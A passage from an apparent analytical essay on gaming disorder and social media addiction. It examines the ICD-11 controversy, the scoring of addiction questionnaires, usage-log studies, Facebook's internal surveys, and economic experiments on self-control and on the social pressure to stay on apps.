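That disagreement became public when the WHO proposed adding gaming disorder to ICD-11. In November 2016, 26 scholars wrote to the WHO asking it to withdraw the proposal, and they published the letter as *Scholars' open debate paper on the World Health Organization ICD-11 Gaming Disorder* (Aarseth, Bean and colleagues, 2017). They accepted that some gamers have serious problems, but argued that few studies had examined actual patients, that the criteria were based too heavily on those for drug use and gambling, and that problem gaming might be a way of coping with other disorders. They also feared that the diagnosis might lead parents and doctors to treat healthy children as ill. In some countries, families had already sent children to military-style "gaming-addiction camps", where some reportedly suffered abuse.

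Clinicians answered that the critics had overlooked patients. Müller and Wölfling, who worked at an outpatient clinic for behavioural addictions in Mainz, pointed out in *Both sides of the story* (2017) that alcohol dependence also often occurs alongside other mental disorders, yet nobody concludes that it doesn't exist. They also addressed the letter's objection that surveys found many more problem gamers than clinics did. They replied that the same is true of alcohol and gambling, and that patients are hard to find when few clinics offer to treat them.

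Susumu Higuchi, whose hospital in Japan had run a programme for internet addiction since 2011, told the Bulletin of the World Health Organization in 2019 that gaming was the main addiction of 241 of the hospital's 269 internet addiction patients. Higuchi and dozens of others also signed *Including gaming disorder in the ICD-11* (Rumpf, Achab and colleagues, 2018), a reply which reported that specialised services for internet-related disorders in Germany had quadrupled between 2008 and 2015. They argued that insurers might refuse to pay for treatment without a diagnosis. They also observed that many critics of the diagnosis came from fields such as media psychology and game research, while supporters came mostly from medicine and public health.

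The difference in background probably explains much of the disagreement. Psychiatrists at addiction clinics rarely meet happy players, while nearly all the players in a researcher's survey are happy. The camps did overlap, however. Joël Billieux, who helped to write the four exclusions, also signed the reply in favour of the diagnosis.

Rising demand for treatment shows that people want help, though it may partly reflect publicity about gaming addiction. It doesn't establish that gaming disorder is a separate illness. Musetti and colleagues cite researchers who studied 3,034 adolescents in Singapore and concluded that problem gaming was better understood as a consequence of conditions such as depression and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. But a patient who hasn't left his room for months needs treatment whichever problem came first, so the clinicians had the better argument on the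 need for treatment. The critics' complaint about borrowed criteria is stronger against DSM-5 than against ICD-11, which leaves out tolerance and withdrawal. It still applies to ICD-11, though, because the criteria for gaming disorder there are almost identical to those for gambling disorder.

The WHO's member states adopted ICD-11, which includes the diagnosis of gaming disorder, at the World Health Assembly in May 2019. The games industry objected, and the American trade body insisted that video games are not addictive.

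Researchers have since had trouble showing that the condition lasts. In one study that Musetti and colleagues review, the diagnosis had changed a year later for 60.4% of the people diagnosed, perhaps because many of the cases were mild. A 2026 review, *Concordance between gambling disorder, alcohol use disorder, and other behavioural addictions*, argues for a common approach to addictive behaviours but acknowledges that rigorous long-term data on stability and impairment are lacking. It cites a five-year study in which excessive involvement was often temporary.

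### Calling oneself addicted

Many more people call themselves addicted to social media than show symptoms that indicate a risk of addiction. Anderson and Wood surveyed an approximately representative sample of 380 American Instagram users. According to Nature Asia's press release *Psychology* (2025), 18% (about 68 people) at least somewhat agreed that they were addicted to Instagram, and 5% substantially agreed. Only 2% (about eight people) showed symptoms that indicated a risk of addiction.

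Anderson and Wood suspect that people learned to apply the word "addiction" to social media from the news. They found 4,383 American news articles from November 2021 to November 2024 containing the phrase "social media addiction" and 50 containing "social media habit". The difference is large, but "social media habit" is an unusual phrase, and journalists have other ways to describe heavy use.

They then ran an experiment with 824 other adult users to test the effect of the addiction label. People prompted to think of their use as an addiction felt less in control of it and blamed both themselves and Instagram more for their overuse. Someone who thinks she has no control may not bother to turn off notifications. But according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Adults who use Instagram a lot overestimate its "addictive" nature* (2025), the comparison group answered the questions without reflecting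 first. Dwelling on overuse might lower a person's sense of control whatever she calls it. A comparison group that reflected on its Instagram "habit" would have isolated the label's effect better.

Two Spanish psychologists who commented on the study for the centre raised other doubts. Natalia Martín-María noted that the average participant was 44 and wanted researchers to repeat the work with people aged 12 to 30. Esther Rincón agreed that habit and addiction are different, but said that clinicians were seeing very serious cases, including children failing at school. She added that patients usually come about another problem, such as anxiety, and the social media problem emerges later.

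The 18% is hard to interpret. Anderson and Wood conclude that for most people excessive use comes from habit rather than addiction, but this leaves out compulsive use. If the late-night watcher says in a survey that she is "somewhat addicted", she may be misusing the clinical term while correctly reporting that she keeps breaking her own resolution.

People's self-labels also aren't arbitrary. In *Abusive Practices, Self-regulation Strategies, and the Language of Addiction*, a 2026 interview study of young people in Spain, only those the researchers had classed as medium- or high-risk smartphone users described themselves in terms of addiction. *Beyond time spent online* (Lehenbauer-Baum, Klaps and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 291 social media users and found that those who judged their own use in response to public warnings scored higher on an addiction questionnaire. The survey can't show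 whether warnings lead people to report more symptoms or people with more symptoms pay more attention to warnings.

Some clinical researchers defend the word "addiction". In *Validation of the DSM-5 internet gaming disorder framework for clinical diagnosis*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 81 patients aged 12 to 19 at Chinese hospitals. The patients' social media use met the ICD-11 gaming criteria, with "gaming" replaced by "social media". The researchers compared these patients with 81 patients with gaming disorder, and with teenagers who regularly used social media or games but had neither disorder. The two patient groups were similar in symptoms, impairment and severity, which the researchers take as support for treating both conditions as behavioural addictions.

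Their figures also fit the distinction between core and peripheral criteria. Preoccupation, which is mostly peripheral, was present in 75 of the 81 social media patients but also in 32 of the 81 regular users. Withdrawal, a core criterion, was present in 74 patients and only 14 regular users. Thirteen of the regular users met at least five DSM-5 criteria, even though the psychiatrists had found no disorder in them under ICD-11.

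The study is weaker as a test of whether social media addiction exists. Every patient met the four ICD-11 requirements because the researchers selected only patients who did. Patients also had to use social media or games for at least forty hours a week, while the regular social media users averaged about nineteen. The study therefore lacked the comparison group that critics of the diagnosis would most want, healthy teenagers with equally heavy use. But the researchers excluded anyone with another current psychiatric disorder, and the remaining patients were still impaired, which counts against the idea that heavy use is always a symptom of something else.

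Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University, takes a position between these researchers and those who would drop the word "addiction". She thinks "maybe addiction is the right word" for the small number of people who can't stop using social media and whose use seriously impairs their lives, but not for the vast majority of users. She is quoted in Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), which opposes the recent verdicts against Meta and YouTube.

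### The four users in the clinic

The late-night watcher starts out of habit, cued by going to bed, and continues compulsively. She watches for an hour and forty minutes longer than she meant to, which adds up to nearly twelve hours a week if it happens every night. That is impaired control, but one evening's regret isn't marked distress, and nothing suggests that videos have displaced the rest of her life. If she had spent a year too tired to work properly and had repeatedly failed to cut down, a clinician could reasonably consider the residual category in ICD-11.

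The streak keeper may not have a habit in the strict sense, because she opens the app deliberately, to save her streak. If the app stopped showing the count, she would stop opening it that day, whereas a person with a strong habit would probably continue for a while. No clinician would diagnose her, but the diagnostic criteria don't address whether the app's design is fair to her.

The loot-box buyer, who can't pay his rent, has suffered the most harm but fits the gaming diagnosis badly. He hardly plays, so gaming can't have taken precedence over the rest of his life. Gambling disorder would fit him better if a clinician accepts loot boxes as gambling, but the clinician would also need to know whether his spending is a lasting pattern or happened on a single evening. A single evening would not establish the disorder, however much harm it caused.

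### From a patient to a product

A diagnosis describes a person, so a high rate of diagnosis among a game's players doesn't by itself show that the game is addictive. Suppose that 2% of the players of a fantasy game meet the ICD-11 criteria, compared with 1% of the players of a racing game. The fantasy game may be harder to put down, or it may attract more lonely people, who would have had the same trouble with another game. To call the fantasy game addictive, a critic would need evidence that it makes its players lose control more than they would have without it. To call one of its features addictive, such as its daily rewards, she would need evidence that the feature contributes to that effect.

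Alcohol is addictive even though most people who drink are fine, so companies don't settle the matter when they reply, as they sometimes do, that most of their users are fine. James Anthony, Lynn Warner and Ronald Kessler estimated in 1994 that about 15% of Americans who had ever drunk alcohol had at some point been dependent on it, compared with 32% for tobacco. Nobody has established a percentage above which a product becomes addictive, and even a small percentage can be a lot of people. If an app's design seriously impaired 2% of its 100 million users, it would harm two million people.

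Nesi argues that calling average use "addiction" shifts attention from fixing designs to diagnosing individuals, which makes it harder to hold platforms responsible. Anderson and Wood's experiment only partly supports her, because people who thought of their use as an addiction blamed themselves more but also blamed Instagram more. Her argument is more persuasive about evidence, since researchers can check whether a feature seriously impairs a small group of teenagers, while a company can easily dismiss the claim that everyone with a phone is an addict.

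A design can also be bad without making anybody ill. If autoplay kept a million people up forty minutes later than they had intended, they would lose sleep even if none of them met the criteria for a disorder. A critic could object to autoplay on those grounds without calling anyone an addict, but she would have to show that the users hadn't wanted to stay up.

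## Measuring problem use with questionnaires and usage logs

Most estimates of how many people have a problem with social media or games come from short questionnaires, because interviewing thousands of people clinically would cost too much. Company logs, a second source, record what people did far more accurately than questionnaires do, but they don't show whether anyone wanted to stop.

### Six questions and five cut-offs

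The Bergen Social Media Addiction Scale, one of the most widely used questionnaires of its kind, has one question for each of Griffiths's six components of addiction. The version in *Social Networking Site Use During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a survey of college students, asks how often people have:

- spent a lot of time thinking about social media or planning to use it;
- felt an urge to use it more and more;
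- used it to forget personal problems;
- tried to cut down without success;
- become restless or troubled when they couldn't use it;
- used it so much that it harmed their job or studies.

The standard scale has six questions, each answered from 1 ("very rarely") to 5 ("very often"), so totals range from 6 to 30. No total has been universally validated as the point where addiction begins, according to *Examining the relationship between problematic social media use and caffeine use disorder*, which uses a cut-off of 18. *Psychometric Properties of Three Simplified Chinese Online-Related Addictive Behavior Instruments* cites a cut-off of 19 from a survey of 5,961 Hungarian adolescents, and *Risk Factors Associated With Social Media Addiction* uses 24. *Social media addiction in five major mental disorders* applies two rules based on individual answers instead. The liberal rule requires a 3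 or more on at least four questions, and the conservative rule requires it on all six.

Suppose Nina answers "sometimes" (3) to every question. Omar answers "very often" (5) to the questions about thinking, urges, forgetting problems and restlessness, but "rarely" (2) to those about failing to cut down and harm to his work.

| Rule | Nina (total 18) | Omar (total 24) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more on four questions | Addicted | Addicted |
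| 3 or more on all six | Addicted | Not addicted |
| Total of 18 or more | Addicted | Addicted |
| Total of 19 or more | Not addicted | Addicted |
| Total of 24 or more | Not addicted | Addicted |

For both of them, the conservative rule and the highest total lead to opposite results. Omar also reaches 24 even though he rarely fails to cut down and his work rarely suffers. A clinician would probably care most about those two answers.

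The cut-offs were also set in different ways. Fanni Bányai and colleagues, who ran the Hungarian survey, grouped the adolescents by their answers and looked for the score that best identified the most troubled group, about 4.5% of the sample. The cut-off of 24 is better grounded because it came from a comparison with clinical diagnoses rather than with answers to the same questionnaire.

Gaming scales have the same problem. The short form of the Internet Gaming Disorder Scale, which Jeroen Lemmens, Patti Valkenburg and Douglas Gentile published in 2015, has one yes-or-no question for each of the nine DSM-5 criteria, and five or more yeses count as disorder. Another nine-question form, by Halley Pontes and Griffiths, has five possible answers to each question, and a criterion is met only if the player chooses "very often". A player who answered "often" to all nine questions would meet none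 of the criteria on that form, but might well answer yes to all nine on the other.

Researchers can also adapt a questionnaire about one activity to measure problem use of another. In *A psychometric approach to assessments of problematic use of online pornography*, Mennig, Tennie and Barke (2020) turned a gaming questionnaire into one for social networks and another for pornography, and tested each on 700 people.

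With so many scales and cut-offs, prevalence estimates vary widely. *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use* (Cheng, Burke and Davis, 2019) cites estimates for problematic internet use ranging from 1.5% to 8.2% in the United States and Europe and from 0.3% to 38% internationally. Some of that spread may reflect real differences between countries, or between students who volunteer for surveys and everyone else, but nobody can tell how much while studies define problematic use differently.

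### When most of the people flagged are fine

Even a good questionnaire with an agreed cut-off would mislead if addiction is rare. Suppose that 2% of an app's users are addicted. A test correctly flags 90% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of everyone else (its specificity). Among 10,000 users:

- 200 are addicted, and the test flags 180 of them;
- 9,800 are not addicted, and the test flags 980 of them.

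The test flags 1,160 people, but only 180 of them, about 16%, are addicted. A newspaper reporting the raw result would say that 11.6% of users were addicted, nearly six times the true figure.

The same test would work well in a clinic where half the patients were addicted, because 90% of those it flagged would be addicted. It would also be useful for ruling out addiction among the app's users, since only 20 of the 8,840 people it cleared would be addicted. So a questionnaire can be a sensible first step before an interview but a poor way to count addicts in the general population.

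Researchers who know a test's error rates can correct the count:

true prevalence = (share flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that gives (0.116 + 0.9 − 1) ÷ 0.8, or 2%. But a small error in the specificity changes the result a lot. If the researchers wrongly believed it was 89% instead of 90%, they would get about 0.8%. Specificity is hard to measure that precisely because clinicians have to interview a large number of people, most of them without a problem.

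### Addicted to friends

In 2021, Satchell, Fido and colleagues used a parody to argue against these scales in *Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire (O-FAQ)*. They took questions from published social media scales, including the Facebook scale that the Bergen scale grew out of, and replaced references to Facebook or social media with "spending time with friends". They gave the resulting 37 questions to 807 people recruited through British universities and online. A rule modelled on the liberal one, which required a score of 3 or more on at least 19 questions, classified 69% of them as addicted to their friends. The conservative rule, which required a 3 or more on all 37 questions, classified five people (0.6%) as addicted.

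The parody scale also passed the usual checks. Scores were stable over four weeks, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.86, and people with higher scores spent more time with friends and took more risks. Supporters of the real scales cite similar evidence. *Social media addiction*, a study of attachment and personality, mentions a retest figure of 0.86 over three months for the Bergen scale. Such a figure shows that a questionnaire measures something consistently, but it could be measuring sociability rather than addiction.

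Defenders have better replies. A 3 on the parody meant "neither agree nor disagree", so a neutral answer counted as a symptom, whereas a 3 on the Bergen scale means "sometimes". People also averaged only 2.4 on the parody's questions about disruption, such as whether seeing friends had hurt their work, compared with 3.3 on those about thinking of friends and wanting to see them. There were about twenty questions of the second kind, so a person could pass the threshold of 19 without reporting any disruption.

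That last point doesn't justify the liberal rule for the Bergen scale, though, because Omar passes it in the same way. The parody discredits lenient scoring and the habit of treating reliability as proof of addiction. It leaves open whether a questionnaire could find people in trouble if it required harm and loss of control and clinicians had checked it.

### Remembered time and recorded time

Surveys often ask people how long they spend on their phones, but people estimate this poorly. Douglas Parry and colleagues (2021) pooled 106 comparisons of self-reported and logged use and found a correlation of only 0.38. *Stress and Mood Associations With Smartphone Use in University Students*, summarising what appears to be the same analysis, reports that fewer than 10% of self-reports fell within 5% of the logged time.

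Self-reports can be too high or too low. In *Systematic Bias in Self-Reported Social Media Use*, 319 students reported spending an average of 146 minutes a day on four social media apps, while their phones logged 102. By contrast, *Video game play is positively correlated with well-being* (Johannes, Vuorre and Przybylski, 2021) found that players of two console games overestimated two weeks of play by an average of only 1.6 hours in one game and half an hour in the other. But the standard deviations of these errors were about 12 and 16 hours, so many individual estimates were far off.

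Worse, the errors may be linked to what researchers want to study. *Problematic Smartphone Usage in Singaporean University Students* cites evidence that people whose estimates were further from their logs were also more depressed and lonelier. If unhappy people tend to overestimate their screen time, a survey will show a link between screen time and unhappiness even if their logged use is no higher than other people's.

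Parry and colleagues found an even weaker correlation, about 0.25, between logged use and scores on problem-use questionnaires, which means logged use accounts for only about 6% of the variation in those scores. A critic could take this as evidence that the questionnaires measure worry more than behaviour, but it is also roughly what one would expect if hours of use and loss of control are different things, as they are for the forty-hour player. The link isn't always negligible, though. Among 495 American adolescents in *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity*, both logged and reported social media use were robustly related to scores on a social media questionnaire.

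### Play time and well-being

Johannes and colleagues used logs mainly to find out whether people who play more feel worse. Electronic Arts and Nintendo supplied play records for 471 players of a Plants vs. Zombies shooter and 2,756 players of Animal Crossing, a gentle game about running an island, and the players reported how they felt over the same two weeks. Those who played ten hours more reported slightly higher well-being, by 0.10 standard deviations for the shooter and 0.06 for Animal Crossing. This may be because happy people play more, and the survey took place during the pandemic, when many other pastimes were unavailable.

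In *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being*, Vuorre, Johannes and colleagues (2022) surveyed 38,935 adult players of seven games up to three times, two weeks apart. They tested whether a person who played more than usual later felt better or worse than usual. An extra hour of play a day predicted a rise of 0.03 points on a 13-point mood scale, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.16. They calculate that, at that rate, the average player would have to play ten more hours a day to notice any difference.

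This is good evidence that playing more doesn't make the typical adult player miserable, but much weaker evidence about a vulnerable minority. If an extra hour a day lowered mood by two points for 2% of players and did nothing to the rest, the average would fall by 0.04 points, which is well within the study's range. The data don't show that such a group exists, but an average this close to zero can't rule it out.

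The sample makes a small group even harder to see. For each game, at most 3% of invited players took part, and those who dropped out were younger and less satisfied with their lives. Vuorre and colleagues also discarded sessions longer than ten hours, about 2% of the total, as likely logging errors. This was reasonable, but a few of those sessions may have been real, and a clinician would want to know about someone who plays for eleven hours without a break.

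Newer datasets cover more games per person. Ballou, Vuorre and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived value of video games, but not hours played, predicts mental well-being*, matched 703 American adults with their records for 150 Nintendo games. An extra hour of play a day was associated with a difference of 0.08 points on a five-point well-being scale, with a range from −0.02 to 0.18. The researchers had decided beforehand that a difference of 0.06 would matter, and the range extends both below and above that threshold, so they call the result inconclusive. More than half the sample hadn't played any of these games in the previous two weeks, and the top tenth averaged only an hour a day, so the study provides little evidence about heavy play.

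Players who thought gaming supported the rest of their lives reported higher well-being, regardless of how much they played. But both measures came from the same survey, and cheerful people may view their hobbies, like everything else, more favorably.

*Open Play*, by Ballou, Földes and colleagues, describes the largest open collection of such data so far. It combines surveys of about 2,000 British and American adults with logs of 1.5 million hours of play on Steam, Xbox and Nintendo, and includes two measurements of gaming disorder symptoms. Researchers can therefore look for people with symptoms instead of relying on averages that hide them. Averages for smaller groups may not help much, since individuals differed far more than groups defined by traits such as age and gender, as Ballou found in *Multi-platform Trace Data Reveal Demographic Differences in Video Game Play*.

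Companies often treat a return visit as a sign of satisfaction, and these data allow a partial test. In *All BANG, little buck* (2026), Ballou, Földes and colleagues followed 555 of the American players through daily surveys, and separately analysed 102,000 sessions of the cleaning game PowerWash Simulator. They asked whether play had met players' needs for freedom, competence and social connection. The answers had little or no relation to whether people played again soon, how long they played or how quickly they came back. Satisfaction could still matter over months, but a quick return seems to be poor evidence that the last session was satisfying.

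### Facebook's own surveys

Facebook could match survey answers to usage logs without needing another company's data. In May 2018, Facebook employees Cheng, Burke and Davis surveyed 20,505 American users and matched their answers with their previous four weeks of activity. They counted use as problematic only if a person reported both a serious harm and a problem with control. A serious harm meant that Facebook "very often" or "always" made them lose sleep, hurt their relationships "very much", hurt their work or studies "greatly", or had a "very negative" effect on their life. A problem with control meant having "very little or no control" over time spent, or being very concerned about missing posts.

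By this definition, 3.1% of American users had a problem. The researchers called the figure an upper bound because stricter definitions require more symptoms. But their definition set a high threshold for each answer, so someone who "sometimes" lost sleep and felt she had "a little control" didn't count. The survey also missed people who had quit Facebook for good.

In November 2021 the Wall Street Journal described internal documents in which Facebook's researchers estimated that about one in eight users reported compulsive use that affected their sleep, work, parenting or relationships. A brief by plaintiffs suing Meta, made public in November 2025, alleges that the 2018 survey also classed 55% of users as having a "mild" problem, and that the company published only the 3.1% figure. Meta says the brief relies on cherry-picked quotations. The three figures may be consistent, since a lower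 threshold includes more people. But readers of the 2019 paper couldn't have known how quickly the number grew as the threshold fell.

In the paper, people with problem use spent 21.6% more time on Facebook than similar users, had 13.5% more sessions and did a larger share of their browsing between midnight and 4 a.m. They spent a smaller share of their time in the News Feed and sent 63% more messages, which doesn't match the usual picture of helpless scrolling. They also rated their time on Facebook as more valuable than other users did. Facebook's feed has changed a great deal since 2018, though, and the results may not hold for short videos.

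### Looking for a marker in the logs

A behavioural marker is a pattern in the logs that identifies people with a problem without asking them. Night use and frequent opening are the obvious candidates, and the European Commission has relied on both in its case against TikTok. To validate a marker, researchers would have to choose a threshold, have clinicians assess people on both sides of it without knowing which side each person was on, and repeat the test on new users. None of the studies described here has validated a marker this way.

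Facebook's figures suggest how hard it would be to identify problem use from usage logs. The difference in total time between users who reported a problem and those who didn't was statistically clear but small, at 0.28 standard deviations. If time followed a bell curve in both groups (a simplification), a threshold that flagged the heaviest 10% of users without a problem would flag only about 16% of those with one. At a prevalence of 3.1%, about 95% of the people flagged would not have reported a problem. The differences in night use and number of sessions were smaller, at 0.16 each.

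Földes (2026) has since tested night use more carefully among gamers. *Late-Night Gaming and Sleep in Adults*, a draft based on 1,578 people in the Open Play data, looked at play between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m. Each extra ten minutes a night was associated with a rise of about 0.9 percentage points in the chance of reporting poor sleep. Földes found no meaningful link between late-night play and sleep duration, daytime sleepiness or general well-being.

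A fixed window also works badly for some people. On days off, the midpoint of the typical participant's sleep was about 6 a.m., so 11 p.m. may have been the middle of their evening. A nurse who finishes a shift at midnight and then plays for an hour would look like an insomniac. Comparing each person's phone use with their own usual bedtime would be fairer, but a company would have to infer that bedtime from the same phone use it was trying to judge.

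Frequent opening is also an imperfect measure of problem use, because it may reflect habit, a busy group chat or a job that involves posting. The count depends on how a session is defined. Facebook counted a new session after a gap of only sixty seconds, so someone who paused to answer the door could be recorded as visiting twice.

Failed attempts to cut down are a more promising measure, because they show that a person didn't do what she had decided to do. The Bergen scale includes a question about them. Logs can also contain signs of them, such as a user overriding a time limit she set or soon reinstalling an app she deleted. In Facebook's study, people who had a problem by Facebook's definition were 2.6 times as likely as others to have deactivated their accounts and come back within the four weeks. But at a prevalence of 3.1%, only about 8% of the people who did this would have had a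 problem. Many of the others may have taken a break for another reason, such as exams.

### The four users and the missing data

The instruments would give roughly these results for the four users. The 30-hour weekly threshold comes from the DSM-5's description of typical cases of internet gaming disorder, which Ballou and colleagues quote.

| Instrument | Late-night watcher | Forty-hour player | Streak keeper | Loot-box buyer |
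|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bergen scale, liberal rule | Possibly | Only if reworded for games | No | No |
| Gaming scale, five of nine | Not applicable | Yes, wrongly | No | Probably not |
| Facebook's definition | Only if she very often loses sleep and feels almost no control | No | No | No |
| Thirty hours a week | No | Yes, wrongly | No | No |
| Night use | Yes | If he plays late | No | No |
| Opening the app every day | Yes | Probably | Yes | No |
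| Failed attempts to cut down | If she has tried | No | No | If he has tried |

These instruments are most likely to miss people who buy loot boxes, whose purchase history would reveal more. But the Open Play records show only what people played and when, not what they bought. Nintendo shared sessions only for games it had published, which made up 63% of Switch play in the sample. Microsoft replaced the titles of Xbox games with codes, so researchers can't tell which game someone was playing late at night. The Open Play researchers built a web app to collect hourly totals from Steam with players' permission, and relied on screenshots for phones.

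Only the companies can connect a person's sessions with her purchases, the notifications that brought her back, the limits she overrode and the version of the product she got in an A/B test. To learn about harm, they would still have to ask users or work with someone who did, and few seem keen to do either. The Oxford Internet Institute's *It's quality not quantity that predicts gamers' wellbeing, new study finds* reports that the researchers approached several large games platforms and found only a couple willing to take part in independent research.

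## Self-control and social pressure as tests of unwanted use

Economists can test whether people want to use an app less by offering them a way to restrict their own future use and seeing who accepts. This requires neither a clinician nor an addiction questionnaire. They consider use excessive when it exceeds what the person would have chosen in advance, and they treat the gap as a self-control problem, so nobody else has to decide how many hours are too many.

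The usual explanation for the gap is present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to the present. Suppose another half-hour of videos will give the late-night watcher 6 points of pleasure, and the resulting tiredness will take away 10 the next day. At noon both are in the future, so she weighs them equally and plans to go to bed. At midnight the pleasure is immediate, and if she gives the next day only half its weight, she compares 6 with 5 and keeps watching. Someone who didn't mind being tired would have planned to stay up, and would have no self-control problem.

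Economists use "habit formation" to mean that using something today increases demand for it tomorrow. It makes present bias more harmful, because each late night of scrolling or gaming makes the next one more likely. It isn't bad in itself, since someone who learns to cook from videos may also want more of them.

People who know they will give in may want a commitment device, which restricts their later choices, such as a time limit they can't lift on the spot. People who have no self-control problem, or don't realise they have one, have little reason to want such a device, so demand for commitment reveals only the problems people know about.

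### Paying people to scroll less

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, tested for addiction in an experiment with 1,933 American adults. They define addiction as habit formation combined with a self-control problem, which doesn't require the impairment that a clinician would look for. They recruited people through Facebook and Instagram advertisements that didn't reveal the subject, and each participant installed an Android app that recorded what was on the screen every five seconds. The experiment ran from March to July 2020 and covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants used for an average of 153 minutes a day.

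The researchers offered a random quarter of the participants $50 for every hour they cut from their average daily use over three weeks, up to $150. This amounted to $2.50 for each hour not spent on the apps. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, this group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others for three weeks, and 12 minutes less for the next three. This lasting effect is the evidence for habit formation. Participants predicted it quite accurately, but they hardly cut down when they learned of the bonus three weeks before it began. People who acted on that prediction would have started cutting down then.

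Separately, a random 60% of participants could set a daily limit for each app. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day. Depending on the version, someone who reached her limit could get more time at once, after a delay of up to twenty minutes, or not at all. The surveys encouraged people to set limits but didn't pay them to do so. At some point, 89% set limits tight enough to have reduced their earlier use, and 78% still had such limits in the last three weeks. Use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks, though about 12 of those minutes moved to other apps on the same phone. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the limits for three weeks.

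### From 16% to 31%

The paper's best-known result, that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, is a model estimate. It is based on the first three weeks with limits, when use fell by 24.3 minutes a day, and assumes that the limits eliminated self-control problems entirely. An incentive of $2.50 an hour had cut use by 56 minutes a day, so a charge of about $1.09 an hour would cut it by 24.3 minutes. In the model, temptation therefore has the same effect as a subsidy of about $1.09 an hour.

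Allcott and colleagues then used the bonus results to estimate how far use feeds on itself. In their model, an extra minute a day over three weeks leads to 0.34 of a minute a day in the next three weeks, 0.10 in the three weeks after that, and so on, which adds up to about 0.49. Someone who stopped giving in to temptation would cut down by resisting, and then cut down further as her habit weakened:

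long-run reduction = 24.3 ÷ (1 − 0.49) ≈ 48 minutes a day

That is 31% of the original 153 minutes.

The calculation assumes that demand changes linearly with price and that habits fade by the same proportion every three weeks. It also leaves out the possibility that one person's use draws in her friends. The assumption about limits is cautious in one respect, because many people overrode theirs, which suggests that some of the problem remained. But the surveys walked participants through setting limits, and the researchers expect that merely offering the feature would have had a smaller effect. The participants were volunteers in the first months of the pandemic, although weighting them to resemble American adults raised the estimate.

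If habits weaken as people cut down, as the model assumes, the effect of the limits should have grown over time. Instead it shrank slightly, to 19 minutes a day in the final week. Allcott and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that people may have lost some of their motivation. The 16% is therefore more reliable than the 31%, because it is a measured difference between randomly chosen groups and doesn't depend on the model's assumption about habits.

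Averages also hide large differences between people. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song returned to the data in a 2026 policy brief, *Digital addiction*, and estimated that self-control problems add less than ten minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than a hundred minutes for 13%. They put the cost of this overuse at about $20 billion a year across American social media users. But they also cite estimates that a single platform gives its American users between $50 billion and over $300 billion a year in value beyond what they pay, so people can overuse a product and still be better off for having it.

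### Two feeds with equal sessions

The researchers had to offer payments and limits because ordinary use doesn't reveal a self-control problem. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain why in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, using a model in which each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self.

The impulsive self reacts first to each video. With probability *p* the video appeals to it, and the user goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise the reflective self decides. The reflective self gets an average value *v* from each video until it has had enough, and after each video there is a probability *q* that it still wants another. Every video also uses up time that would have been worth *W* elsewhere. This gives:

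expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both lines, the first term covers the videos the user wants, and the second covers those she watches after she has had enough. Suppose *v* is 3 and *W* is 1, and compare a feed of cookery lessons with a feed of cliffhanger clips.

| | Cookery feed | Cliffhanger feed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that she still wants another video (q) | 0.9 | 0.8 |
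| Chance that impulse carries her on (p) | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Videos she wants | 10 | 5 |
| Videos she watches after she has had enough | 4 | 9 |
| Session length | 14 | 14 |
| Net value | 2 × 10 − 4 = 16 | 2 × 5 − 9 = 1 |

Both sessions last fourteen videos, so a ranking score based on watch time would treat the feeds alike, even though the cookery feed is worth sixteen times as much to her. The cliffhanger feed is mostly harder to leave. Counting visits wouldn't separate the feeds either, because she opens both, since each is worth something to her overall.

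Now suppose the company makes the cliffhanger clips slightly harder to leave. Sessions get longer, which looks like an improvement in an A/B test. Once sessions reach fifteen videos, the feed is worth nothing to the user, and if the company goes any further, she stops opening it. The model accounts for the heavy user who suddenly deletes her account. It also shows how a company that wants to please its users can end up making the feed less valuable to them, because it observes how long their sessions are but not what they get out of them.

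In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user could gain on balance from clips that become harder to leave, at least up to a point, if they also become more enjoyable. But the researchers probably overestimate how readily people quit, because they assume that the reflective self alone decides whether to open the app and accurately foresees how the session will go. People often open apps out of habit, and participants in *Digital Addiction* who had neither limits nor a bonus underestimated their future use by about 4%, even after the researchers reminded them of their past use. Someone could therefore keep returning to a feed that makes her worse off.

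The 2026 brief uses the same idea to define an addictive feature as one that users would rather not have when they choose in advance, even though they use it in the moment. A feature is merely engaging if it makes people want to allow themselves more time. Autoplay, for example, might be addictive for a news feed and engaging for a concert. A company could find out by asking users the day before which version they wanted. Allcott and colleagues say that courts and legislators need more research on this distinction.

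### Leaving alone and leaving together

Without any lapse of self-control, a student may also use TikTok against her wishes because everyone she knows is there. If she leaves alone, she misses the jokes and invitations. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) tested for this among American college students in summer 2023. The main analysis included 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users.

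The students chose repeatedly between keeping their account and giving it up for four weeks in return for various sums of money. The researchers told them that a computer would make some of them a real offer and apply the choices they had made, so they had no reason to exaggerate. The students then considered a larger study in which all participants at their university would give up their accounts. It would go ahead only if the researchers recruited two-thirds of the students there.

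| Arrangement for four weeks | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves alone | Would need to receive $55 | Would need to receive $47 |
| She leaves after everyone else taking part has been asked to | Would need to receive $39 | Would need to receive $37 |
| Everyone taking part leaves, including her | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

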